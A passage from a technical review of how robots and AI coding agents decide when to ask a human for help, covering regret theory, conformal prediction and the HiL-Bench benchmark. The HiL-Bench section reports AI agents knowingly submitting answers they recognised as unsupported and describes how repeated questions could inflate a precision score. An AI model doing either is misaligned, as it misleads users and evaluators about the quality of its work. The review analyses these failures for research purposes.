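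In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked its labels for objects it had found. Under fixed rules, the robot sent an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. Only 47% of these alerts led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. With a learned policy that considered how useful help was likely to be, the share rose to 63%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The policy also sent fewer alerts, 10.7 per session instead of 17.0, and the robot explored 14% more ground.

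More than a third of the alerts still failed under the better policy. Jiang and colleagues note that real users may respond late or ignore an alert, which their simulation leaves out. It does include differences in skill. With the same fixed rules, the robot covered 8.3 square metres per alert when the simulated helper imitated experienced operators and 4.7 when it imitated beginners. An oracle trained with a perfect expert would learn to ask at moments when a beginner might not be able to help.

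They also measured the value of help more directly, by replaying each of 40 moments from simulated runs with and without an intervention. Help increased the area explored by an average of 7.7 square metres. Unlike the trained oracle, this comparison doesn't depend on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm searched for a policy, but it tests only one intervention at a time.

Imperfect experts can also change which methods work. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) compared methods that consult an existing controller while learning to control a machine. They deliberately made the controllers worse. One method did worse than learning without an expert when the controller was about as good as unaided learning could become. Methods that switch control between the controller and the learner during training collapsed when the controller was badly tuned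 in later use. YRC-Bench forbids consulting the expert during training, as these systems do, but their failures show why a ranking based on excellent experts may not hold for ordinary ones.

### A teacher with five rules

*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), an earlier navigation study, used a reference that needed no training. Its agent searched simulated houses for objects, such as a towel in the kitchen. The agent could ask for help a limited number of times, and an adviser answered each request by describing the next few correct moves.

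The agent learned when to ask by imitating a teacher that knew the map and the goal. Nguyen and colleagues considered an optimal teacher too expensive to compute, because the best moments to ask depend on the agent's internal state and on navigation skills that keep changing during training. Their teacher instead asks when any of five conditions holds:

- The agent has strayed too far from the shortest path.
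- Its probabilities for the next move are nearly uniform.
- It has stayed in one place for several steps.
- It has at least as many requests left as steps.
- It has reached the goal but is about to walk on.

| When the agent asks | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| At the start, until requests run out | 40.3% | 20.0% |
| At random | 43.0% | 25.1% |
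| When the learned policy says so | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| When the teacher says so | 52.3% | 35.0% |

In new houses, the learned policy achieved 95% of the teacher's advantage over random asking. This shows that the agent imitated the teacher well, but not that it asked at nearly the best moments. Nguyen and colleagues mention that other settings produce a more successful teacher that is harder to imitate. The gap between the same agent and that teacher would be larger.

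### Fixing the success rate instead

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) evaluates requests for help without an oracle or a penalty for asking. It introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The user sets a target success rate, and the evaluator measures how often the robot has to ask for help to reach it.

The language model lists four possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. Ren and colleagues first run it on 400 calibration cases with known answers and record the probability of the correct option. They then set a cutoff low enough for the correct option to reach it in at least the target share of these cases, with a small safety margin. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces sets of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. In use, the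 robot keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and both a plastic and a metal bowl remain, it asks which one. For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability that the correct option receives at any step.

In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target was to choose a correct plan in 75% of trials. KnowNo did so in 76% and asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler method without conformal calibration, tuned to the same planning success, asked at 72%. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help at 67% of steps, compared with 81% for the simpler method. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks.

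A less capable model can still reach the target by asking for help more often. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo kept planning success in the kitchen at 87%, but the request rate rose to 86%. In the food-sorting test, the robot planned correctly in 41% of trials without help. If help always worked, a hindsight oracle could reach 76% by asking in 35% of trials, whereas KnowNo asked in 92%. Much of that difference may be unavoidable, because some instructions were ambiguous and the unaided robot sometimes guessed right by luck. Conformal prediction also keeps the number of options small, but that doesn't minimise requests, because a choice between two options interrupts a person just as a choice between four does.

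KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always gives the right help and that calibration cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. YRC-Bench breaks the second assumption by design, because it tests the novice on unfamiliar tasks.

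## Regret against a mentor when one mistake can be final

KnowNo's target success rate allows a certain share of failures, which is reasonable when a failure leaves toy food in the wrong place, but even one failure may be too many for a surgical robot. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study agents that must learn under such conditions. They use "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every action to see what works, and those guarantees rest on the assumption that no single mistake does too much harm.

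The model has $T$ steps. At step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks a mentor. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which assigns an action to every input. If the agent asks, it learns the mentor's action and takes it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run.

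The agent never sees these payoffs, and its only feedback is the mentor's answers. In real life, people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The reference policy is the mentor, on the same inputs that the agent meets. In an early version of the paper, regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

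The published version takes the logarithm of each product before subtracting. If this multiplicative regret is $r$, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-r}$ times the mentor's, so a regret of 0.01 means the agent is about 99% as likely to avoid it. The logarithms matter when the mentor is bad. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of getting through the run and the agent has a 0.001% chance, the plain difference is less than 0.001, which looks excellent, but the multiplicative regret is 4.6.

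### Why a low average is not enough

Online learning is the study of agents that learn from a stream of cases while acting on them. Its usual goal is for the average regret per step to approach zero. Suppose the mentor is perfect and the agent has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps. The average regret per step is small, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is only $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

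A longer run makes the problem clearer. In each row below, the risk per step approaches zero as the number of steps grows:

| Risk per step | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, $T=100$ | $T=10{,}000$ | $T=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt T$ | 0.003% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| $1/T$ | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The last row is the only one in which the total risk also approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent knows $T$ in advance and takes smaller risks at each step when the run is longer. Regret doesn't shrink during a run, since later caution can't undo a risk already taken.

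An agent that always asks has zero regret, so the number of requests must also be sublinear, meaning that the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero. The requirements on regret and requests stay separate, and no weight converts requests into risk.

### Learning from similar cases

To ask less often, the agent has to apply the mentor's old answers to new inputs. The assumption that makes this possible is local generalization. For some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

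$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

When the input is $x$, the payoff from the mentor's action for $x$ and the payoff from the mentor's action for another input $x'$ differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. With $L=0.5$ and a distance of 0.02, reusing the mentor's answer for $x'$ adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. They argue that if the risk instead jumps at exactly 3 mm, a better numerical description of the X-ray would place the two spots far apart. This makes the assumption that advice carries over to nearby cases easier to satisfy in principle, but the agent then needs to measure distances in the better description.

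Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose the mentor takes an unusual action only on one narrow, hidden range of inputs, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. An agent that rarely asks will probably never find that range, and will almost certainly make a fatal mistake over a long run. The usual alternative is to give the agent prior beliefs about the environment. For example, the guarantee in the Alignment Forum post *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* requires the learner's beliefs about catastrophe to contain a grain of truth.

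### Why the problem is impossible in general

Local generalization is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of requests has regret that grows without limit in some environments. In the environments they construct, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal strips. A coin flip for each strip decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the strip, but its payoff falls towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. Because the two actions are equally good at every edge, the agent can't use an answer in one strip to infer which action is safe in the next, and it can only guess in any strip where it hasn't asked.

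The proof uses $\sqrt{gT}$ strips, where $g$ is the limit on requests, to avoid having too few or too many. With few strips, the agent could ask once in each and learn everything. With as many strips as steps, each would be so narrow that a wrong action could add a risk of at most $L/(2T)$. Even an agent that was wrong every time would then get through all $T$ steps with a probability of about $e^{-L/2}$ or more, which is 61% for $L=1$.

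For example, let $L=1$ and allow 1,000 requests in a million steps. The formula gives about 31,600 strips, and the agent has to guess in at least 97% of them. It takes the wrong action on about 484,000 steps, each with an average 0.000008 risk of catastrophe. It has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the inputs are uniformly random and the payoffs never change.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

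The agent fails on the strips because the mentor's policy can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The positive result rules this out by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity. For policies with two actions, there are two standard measures of complexity.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of actions. For example, policies of the form "operate if the spot is larger than some threshold" can produce either action on a single spot. But given two spots of different sizes, no threshold leads to operating on only the smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1.

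The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time and revealing the correct action after each guess. It is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale, because the adversary can always pick an input in the middle of the range where the correct action is still unknown.

The guarantee holds for any inputs if the Littlestone dimension is finite, and for smoothed inputs if the VC dimension is finite. Inputs are smoothed if an adversary may choose the distribution of each one, but no region can have more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. With a uniform baseline and $\sigma=0.1$, a region that covers 1% of the space can receive at most 10% of the inputs on average.

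The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a concrete version for two actions and smoothed inputs:

1. Before the run, choose a finite set of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, let the candidates vote by weight. The probability of proposing an action is the total weight of the candidates that favour it.
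3. Look through the stored inputs where the mentor took the proposed action, and find the nearest one. If its distance is greater than a threshold $\varepsilon$, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and store the input with the answer.
4. If there is a stored input within that distance, take the proposed action.
5. On a randomly chosen share $k/T$ of all steps, also ask the mentor in order to train the learner. Divide the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor by $e$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

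The voting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. When the agent acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action on an input at most $\varepsilon$ away, so local generalization limits the added risk to $L\varepsilon$. Let $n$ be the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, and $d$ the VC dimension. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

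$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\right).$$

Multiplying by $L\varepsilon$ gives a limit on the total added risk:

$$L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\right).$$

For multiplicative regret, this limit is divided by the smallest possible payoff, which must be positive. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, $d$ is that dimension and the $1/\sigma$ term disappears.

The limit on mistakes rises with $T$, but the harm per mistake falls faster. In one dimension with a million steps, leaving out the factor in brackets, the limit is about 32 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most $0.001L$. The number of requests grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which is slower than $T$. With more than two actions, the agent can run a separate copy of the learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it.

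The problem is easier for one-dimensional policies that switch actions only a few times. For these, Plaut and colleagues have another algorithm that works on any sequence of inputs. It divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, and reuses the answer there. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and asks again. The bounds for this algorithm have explicit constants. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1, $L=1$, and the mentor uses a single threshold, then over a million steps one setting of the algorithm asks on at most 16% of steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.4 percentage points below the mentor's.

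### When actions change what comes next

Most systems also have a task to complete, and their actions affect which situations they face next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave, and nobody resets the agent.

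An agent without help has no reliable way to avoid a mistake that can't be undone. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each runs separately from the same starting state. Some earlier work compares the two only in the states that the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action there is equally bad.

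The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first turns a standard learner, which sees the correct action after every step, into one that asks for help on $k$ random steps on average and learns only from those. If the original learner has regret $R(k)$ over $k$ steps, the new one has regret of at most $(T/k)R(k)$ over $T$ steps. The second adds the distance test, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe.

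The third doesn't change the algorithm at all. It shows that

$$\text{regret in reward}\le(T+1)\times\text{total added risk},$$

where the total added risk is the limit from the catastrophe model. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues consider the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the states that the agent visits. Subtracting this from the mentor's reward in its own run gives the state-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's states are. Subtracting the agent's reward from it gives the action-based regret, which measures how much worse the agent's actions are in those states.

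Local generalization now also applies to the probabilities of the next state, so a wrong action in a familiar state can change the probability of any set of next states by at most $L\varepsilon$. Over the whole run, these changes total at most the total added risk. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the state-based regret is at most $T$ times that risk. The action-based regret adds at most the total added risk once more. If the total added risk over 1,000 steps is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 10 of a possible 1,000 units of reward.

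The reduction needs a guarantee that covers every payoff function consistent with local generalization, including functions built from next-state probabilities. Avoiding catastrophe in a particular environment therefore doesn't ensure a high reward there.

The assumption about next states is demanding because it compares the probabilities of exact states, regardless of how close those states are. If two actions move a robot to exactly predictable positions a millimetre apart, the outcomes count as completely different. Still, Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states. Two earlier results from 2019, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, cover only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

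### What zero regret would mean in use

An agent with zero regret is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor takes a 0.001 risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, it has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agent that copies it perfectly has the same chance and zero regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid any application where no such mentor exists.

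That is a reasonable reply, but the published paper expresses it as a payoff close to 1 at each step, which 0.999 satisfies. The early version requires the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run to be close to 1, which is the better test. Kosoy's result goes further in one respect, because her agent can eventually earn more reward than a mediocre mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

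The guarantee also depends on knowing the length of the run. If the length is unknown, the extension suggests a standard remedy: assume a short run and double the assumed length whenever the agent reaches the end. This works for average regret in ordinary online learning, but it can't make the total risk go to zero, because the first short stretch contributes a fixed amount of risk however long the run turns out to be. Starting with a long assumed run could make that amount small.

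For complex inputs, the bounds are barely informative about any realistic run. With ten dimensions, the main term is proportional to $T^{-1/22}\log T$, which rises until $T$ reaches about 3.6 billion steps and doesn't fall below 1 until about $10^{44}$ steps. Real performance could be much better, since the bound covers the worst environment that satisfies the assumptions. But a developer can't work out how much better from the theorem, because it leaves out constant factors and depends on $L$, which may be unknown.

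An evaluator also cannot easily measure the regret directly, because the payoffs are hidden. Even if the steps were independent and the risk constant, an evaluator would need about 3 million steps without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk per step is below one in a million.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Building the set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, and the distance test amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't exist. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests. The general approach has some experimental support. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several rules for asking in unfamiliar situations in the video game CoinRun, and found that asking helped consistently. Its experiments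 used agents trained with PPO, so they don't test these bounds.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

A mentor may also be too expensive, or unavailable when an organisation runs many systems at once. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. The reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent starts with one familiar input where acting is known to be beneficial, and the reward for acting changes gradually as inputs get further from it.

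Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains on inputs further than $\ln T$ from the familiar one. It divides the remaining space into small cells and acts in each until the evidence shows that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell for the rest of the run. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret goes to zero. They also prove that some caution is necessary, because an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret when very distant inputs are common enough. But if every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero.

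This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor because the total regret can keep growing. A mentor's answer identifies an action without the agent having to try the alternatives. Abstaining is safe but gives the agent no information about what would have happened, so without a mentor it can learn only by taking some harmful actions. Liaw and Plaut point out that no loss in their model is strictly irreparable, since any single loss becomes negligible on average over a long enough run.

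## HiL-Bench and coding agents that can ask questions

An agent that abstains gets no new information, but one that asks a person may get the fact it was missing and carry on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents do this. Its oracle baseline is the full-information ceiling, the same agent's success rate when it receives every missing fact at the start.

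### How the tasks work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro and require changes to a large codebase, and the rest come from BIRD and require a database query in SQL. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, creating 1,131 gaps that they call blockers. About 42% of blockers are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones.

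The agent can ask a simulated person questions. A language model (Llama 3.3 70B) compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the stored answer. Otherwise it receives the reply "irrelevant question". A question that is too general gets no answer, and a question about several blockers gets an answer to at most one.

Measured against human labels, this judge had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one good question in eleven. If those rejections were independent, an agent that asked one good question about each of four blockers, and never rephrased, would get all four answers only 69% of the time. An agent that always knew when to ask could therefore still fall short of the ceiling.

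Each blocker must have one exact answer that the agent can't guess or find in the files. Elfeki and colleagues enforce this with two checks. Without the answers, the reference models may pass a task at most 5% of the time. With all the answers, at least one model must pass about 85% to 90% of the time. These checks select tasks where the missing facts are almost the only obstacle, so the selection itself produces a large gap between pass rates with and without the answers. The gap doesn't measure how often missing facts cause agents to fail in ordinary work.

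Another test checked whether the gaps appear only through exploration. Claude Opus 4.6 received the text of the database tasks and could ask questions, but couldn't inspect the database or run queries. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because they are often visible in the request itself. An agent evidently can't do well here by asking all its questions before it starts, although the result doesn't show when in a task a question is most useful.

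### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Let $Q$ be the set of questions that the agent asks and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ those that target a blocker. Let $B$ be the set of blockers in the task and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those that the agent's questions resolve. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

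Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces five blockers and asks 50 questions. It resolves four blockers, so its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions are relevant, so its precision is 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, while Ask-F1 is $2\times0.08\times0.8/0.88$, or 14.5%.

If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the score simplifies to $2h/(n+k)$ for an agent that resolves $h$ of $k$ blockers with $n$ questions. The agent in the example scores 8/55. It would have scored 8/9, or 89%, if it had asked only the four relevant questions.

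### Results against the ceiling

The success rates below are pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The share of the ceiling is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Tasks | Model | Ceiling | With questions allowed | Share of ceiling | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 6% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
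| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 20% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 43% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 2% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 6% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
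| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 14% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The published figures don't all agree. The paper's text and Elfeki and colleagues' April summary put the best results with questions allowed at 38% for database tasks and 12% for software, but the paper's table has 39.3% and 9.4%. The table is the better guide because it matches the fuller results in the appendix. The paper's web page gives headline ranges of 75–89% with full information and 4–24% with questions allowed. The 4–24% range matches the table's averages over the two domains, but the table's averages with full information run from 77% to 87%. The 75–89% range instead fits the ranges in the paper's text, 86–91% for database tasks and 64–88% for software, which probably come from earlier runs.

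The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, raises another discrepancy. Its scores match the paper's for the weakest models but are far higher for the others:

| Model | Paper, both domains | Leaderboard, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 39.7% |
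| Claude Opus 5.5 | | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 65.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | 77.3% |
| Muse Wonder | | 79.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 14 points, which is too much to be chance on 300 tasks, so the evaluation has probably changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the rise, and in its commentary it still calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best model, with 24%. New models' scores can therefore be compared only with the leaderboard's own scores for older models. Even by that comparison, the best score has doubled since the spring, and the paper's claim that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its ceiling is out of date.

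The leaderboard doesn't include ceilings for the new models, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. Muse Wonder's 79.7% is already within the range of the spring models' ceilings. Its remaining gap would be about 5 points if its own ceiling is 85%, but about 18 points if its ceiling is 98%. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the answers could have been in a new model's training data. Repeating the check without the question tool would help detect this, since a model that had memorized the answers would pass without asking.

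### How the agents failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts by the original four models. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom detected missing information. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, although these tasks have four blockers on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but many were too broad to get an answer. All four models did worse on software tasks, and the researchers suggest that familiar engineering conventions made a confident guess look safe.

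Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck. According to the April summary, it did so and then submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", where the agent pursues the wrong goal or knowingly submits bad work. But that figure covers only 20 failures, all from database runs without the question tool, when Claude had nobody to ask. With the tool available, the share was 40%, again of 20 failures, so the evidence that Claude does this even when it can ask for help is only eight attempts.

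The failures also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of tasks with its default instructions. When told that it had to ask or it would fail, it passed 53% and asked an average of 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. The best instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code.

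Codex used the same model before and after, so much of its low score came from reluctance to ask, not inability to ask well. This reluctance, like the implicit escalation thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured, may reflect an assumption about how much the user minds interruptions. Still, Trinh and colleagues found that every system remained well below its ceiling and that recall was the main weakness.

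### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Elfeki and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to stop agents from gaining recall by flooding the user with questions. It does this well, as the 50-question example shows, whereas success rates alone would not. Precision and recall also distinguish agents that ask too few questions from those that ask badly.

But Ask-F1 assigns no loss to errors or interruptions, so it does not measure regret. Suppose two agents face a task with four blockers. The first asks two questions and resolves two blockers. The second asks eight and resolves all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second has the information to finish the task correctly. If a wrong result is as bad as 20 questions, the first agent's total loss is 22 and the second's is 8, assuming the second then succeeds. If a wrong result is as bad as four questions, the totals are 6 and 8, and the first agent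 is better. Elfeki and colleagues say that asking too much is as bad as asking too little, but that depends on the user and the task.

The metric does imply a rule for when to ask, though an odd one. Suppose an agent has resolved $h$ of $k$ blockers with $n$ questions, and its next question has a probability $p$ of resolving another. Asking raises its expected score if

$$\frac{2(h+p)}{n+1+k}>\frac{2h}{n+k},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p>\frac{h}{n+k}=\frac{\text{Ask-F1}}{2}.$$

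An agent with a score of 30% should ask any question with more than a 15% chance of being useful, while one with a score of 80% should require more than 40%. This threshold depends on how well the agent has asked so far, whereas the threshold under the cost rule depends on how harmful an error is and how burdensome a request is. An agent's score therefore sets the same threshold whether a wrong guess would misname a column or delete a customer's records.

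An agent can also get a good Ask-F1 score while failing every task. The benchmark is designed so that one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent that resolves three of four blockers in every task, without wasting a question, therefore has an Ask-F1 of 86% but a success rate of about zero. An agent that resolves every blocker in 40% of the tasks and asks nothing in the rest has an Ask-F1 of only 57%, but it could pass 40% of the tasks.

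Elfeki and colleagues argue that recall directly determines the pass rate because every blocker matters. But average recall doesn't show how often an agent finds all of them. An agent that finds each of four blockers independently with a probability of 61% finds all four in 14% of attempts, and at 90% it finds all four in 66%. In the software results, a higher Ask-F1 also didn't always mean a higher success rate, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest success rate.

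Two smaller problems concern precision. The definition, as printed, counts a relevant question again each time it is repeated. An agent that asks four questions and resolves one of four blockers scores 25%, but could raise its score to 38% by repeating the useful question twelve times. HiL-Bench also has no tasks with nothing missing, so an agent can assume there is a gap in every task and be right. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of question-asking in code generation, avoids both problems. It counts a question as relevant only if it matches a gap that earlier questions haven't covered, and it includes questions asked on 80 fully specified tasks in the total used to calculate precision.

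Every blocker also counts equally, and each is critical by design. An agent must notice that something is missing, but it has little need to tell important gaps from unimportant ones, a skill that Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark described earlier, does require.

### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a task, so they used a related reward that gives feedback on each question. The model gains 0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also receives a reward equal to the share of blockers it found. They trained separate versions on 120 tasks from each domain and tested on 30 others from each.

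| Test tasks | Measure | Before | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | pass@3 | 11% | | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software | pass@3 | 1% | | 7% |

The model clearly got better at asking questions, though with 30 test tasks the gains in pass@3 amount to about four database tasks and two software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every training task had at least three blockers and the same question tool. The model could also have learned that something is always missing in this setting and that asking helps. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that detects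 real gaps should ask almost no questions on them.

The reward also determines when a question is worth asking. In a task with four blockers, finding one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. That threshold may suit a patient colleague, but it wasn't derived from the value of anyone's time.

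Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) base their reward on evidence about which questions help. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports and measured how strongly each kind was associated with a coding agent's success. Error messages and similar details about the failure had the strongest association. They also found that the questions a user could plausibly answer tend to be about the program's observable behavior, not its internal state. HiL-Bench's simulated person, by contrast, has the answer to every blocker.

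Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a separate agent starts work. The agent fixed 36.8% of the faults with CLARITI's help, the same as with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions while GPT-5 asked 5.1. They report this result as 88% of the full-information ceiling. That figure overstates how much the questions helped, because the agent can fix many of these faults without asking anything. In an overlapping sample, it fixed 23.7% from incomplete reports alone. Measured from that baseline, the questions recovered about 70% of the possible improvement. HiL-Bench largely avoids this problem because its checks keep the success rate near zero when the agent gets no answers.

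### Pairing complete and incomplete tasks

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measures how an information gap affects the work itself. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

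The evaluation separates completion (doing the task) from compliance (obeying its constraints), and success requires both. In the permissions task, for example, an agent that sets the right permissions but reads a forbidden credentials file completes the task but does not succeed. The same constraints apply in all seven versions, even when the request omits them.

Agents got no reply when they asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues instead estimate what a reply would have been worth. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked for clarification, and let $F$ be the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated success is

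$$J^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)J+CF.$$

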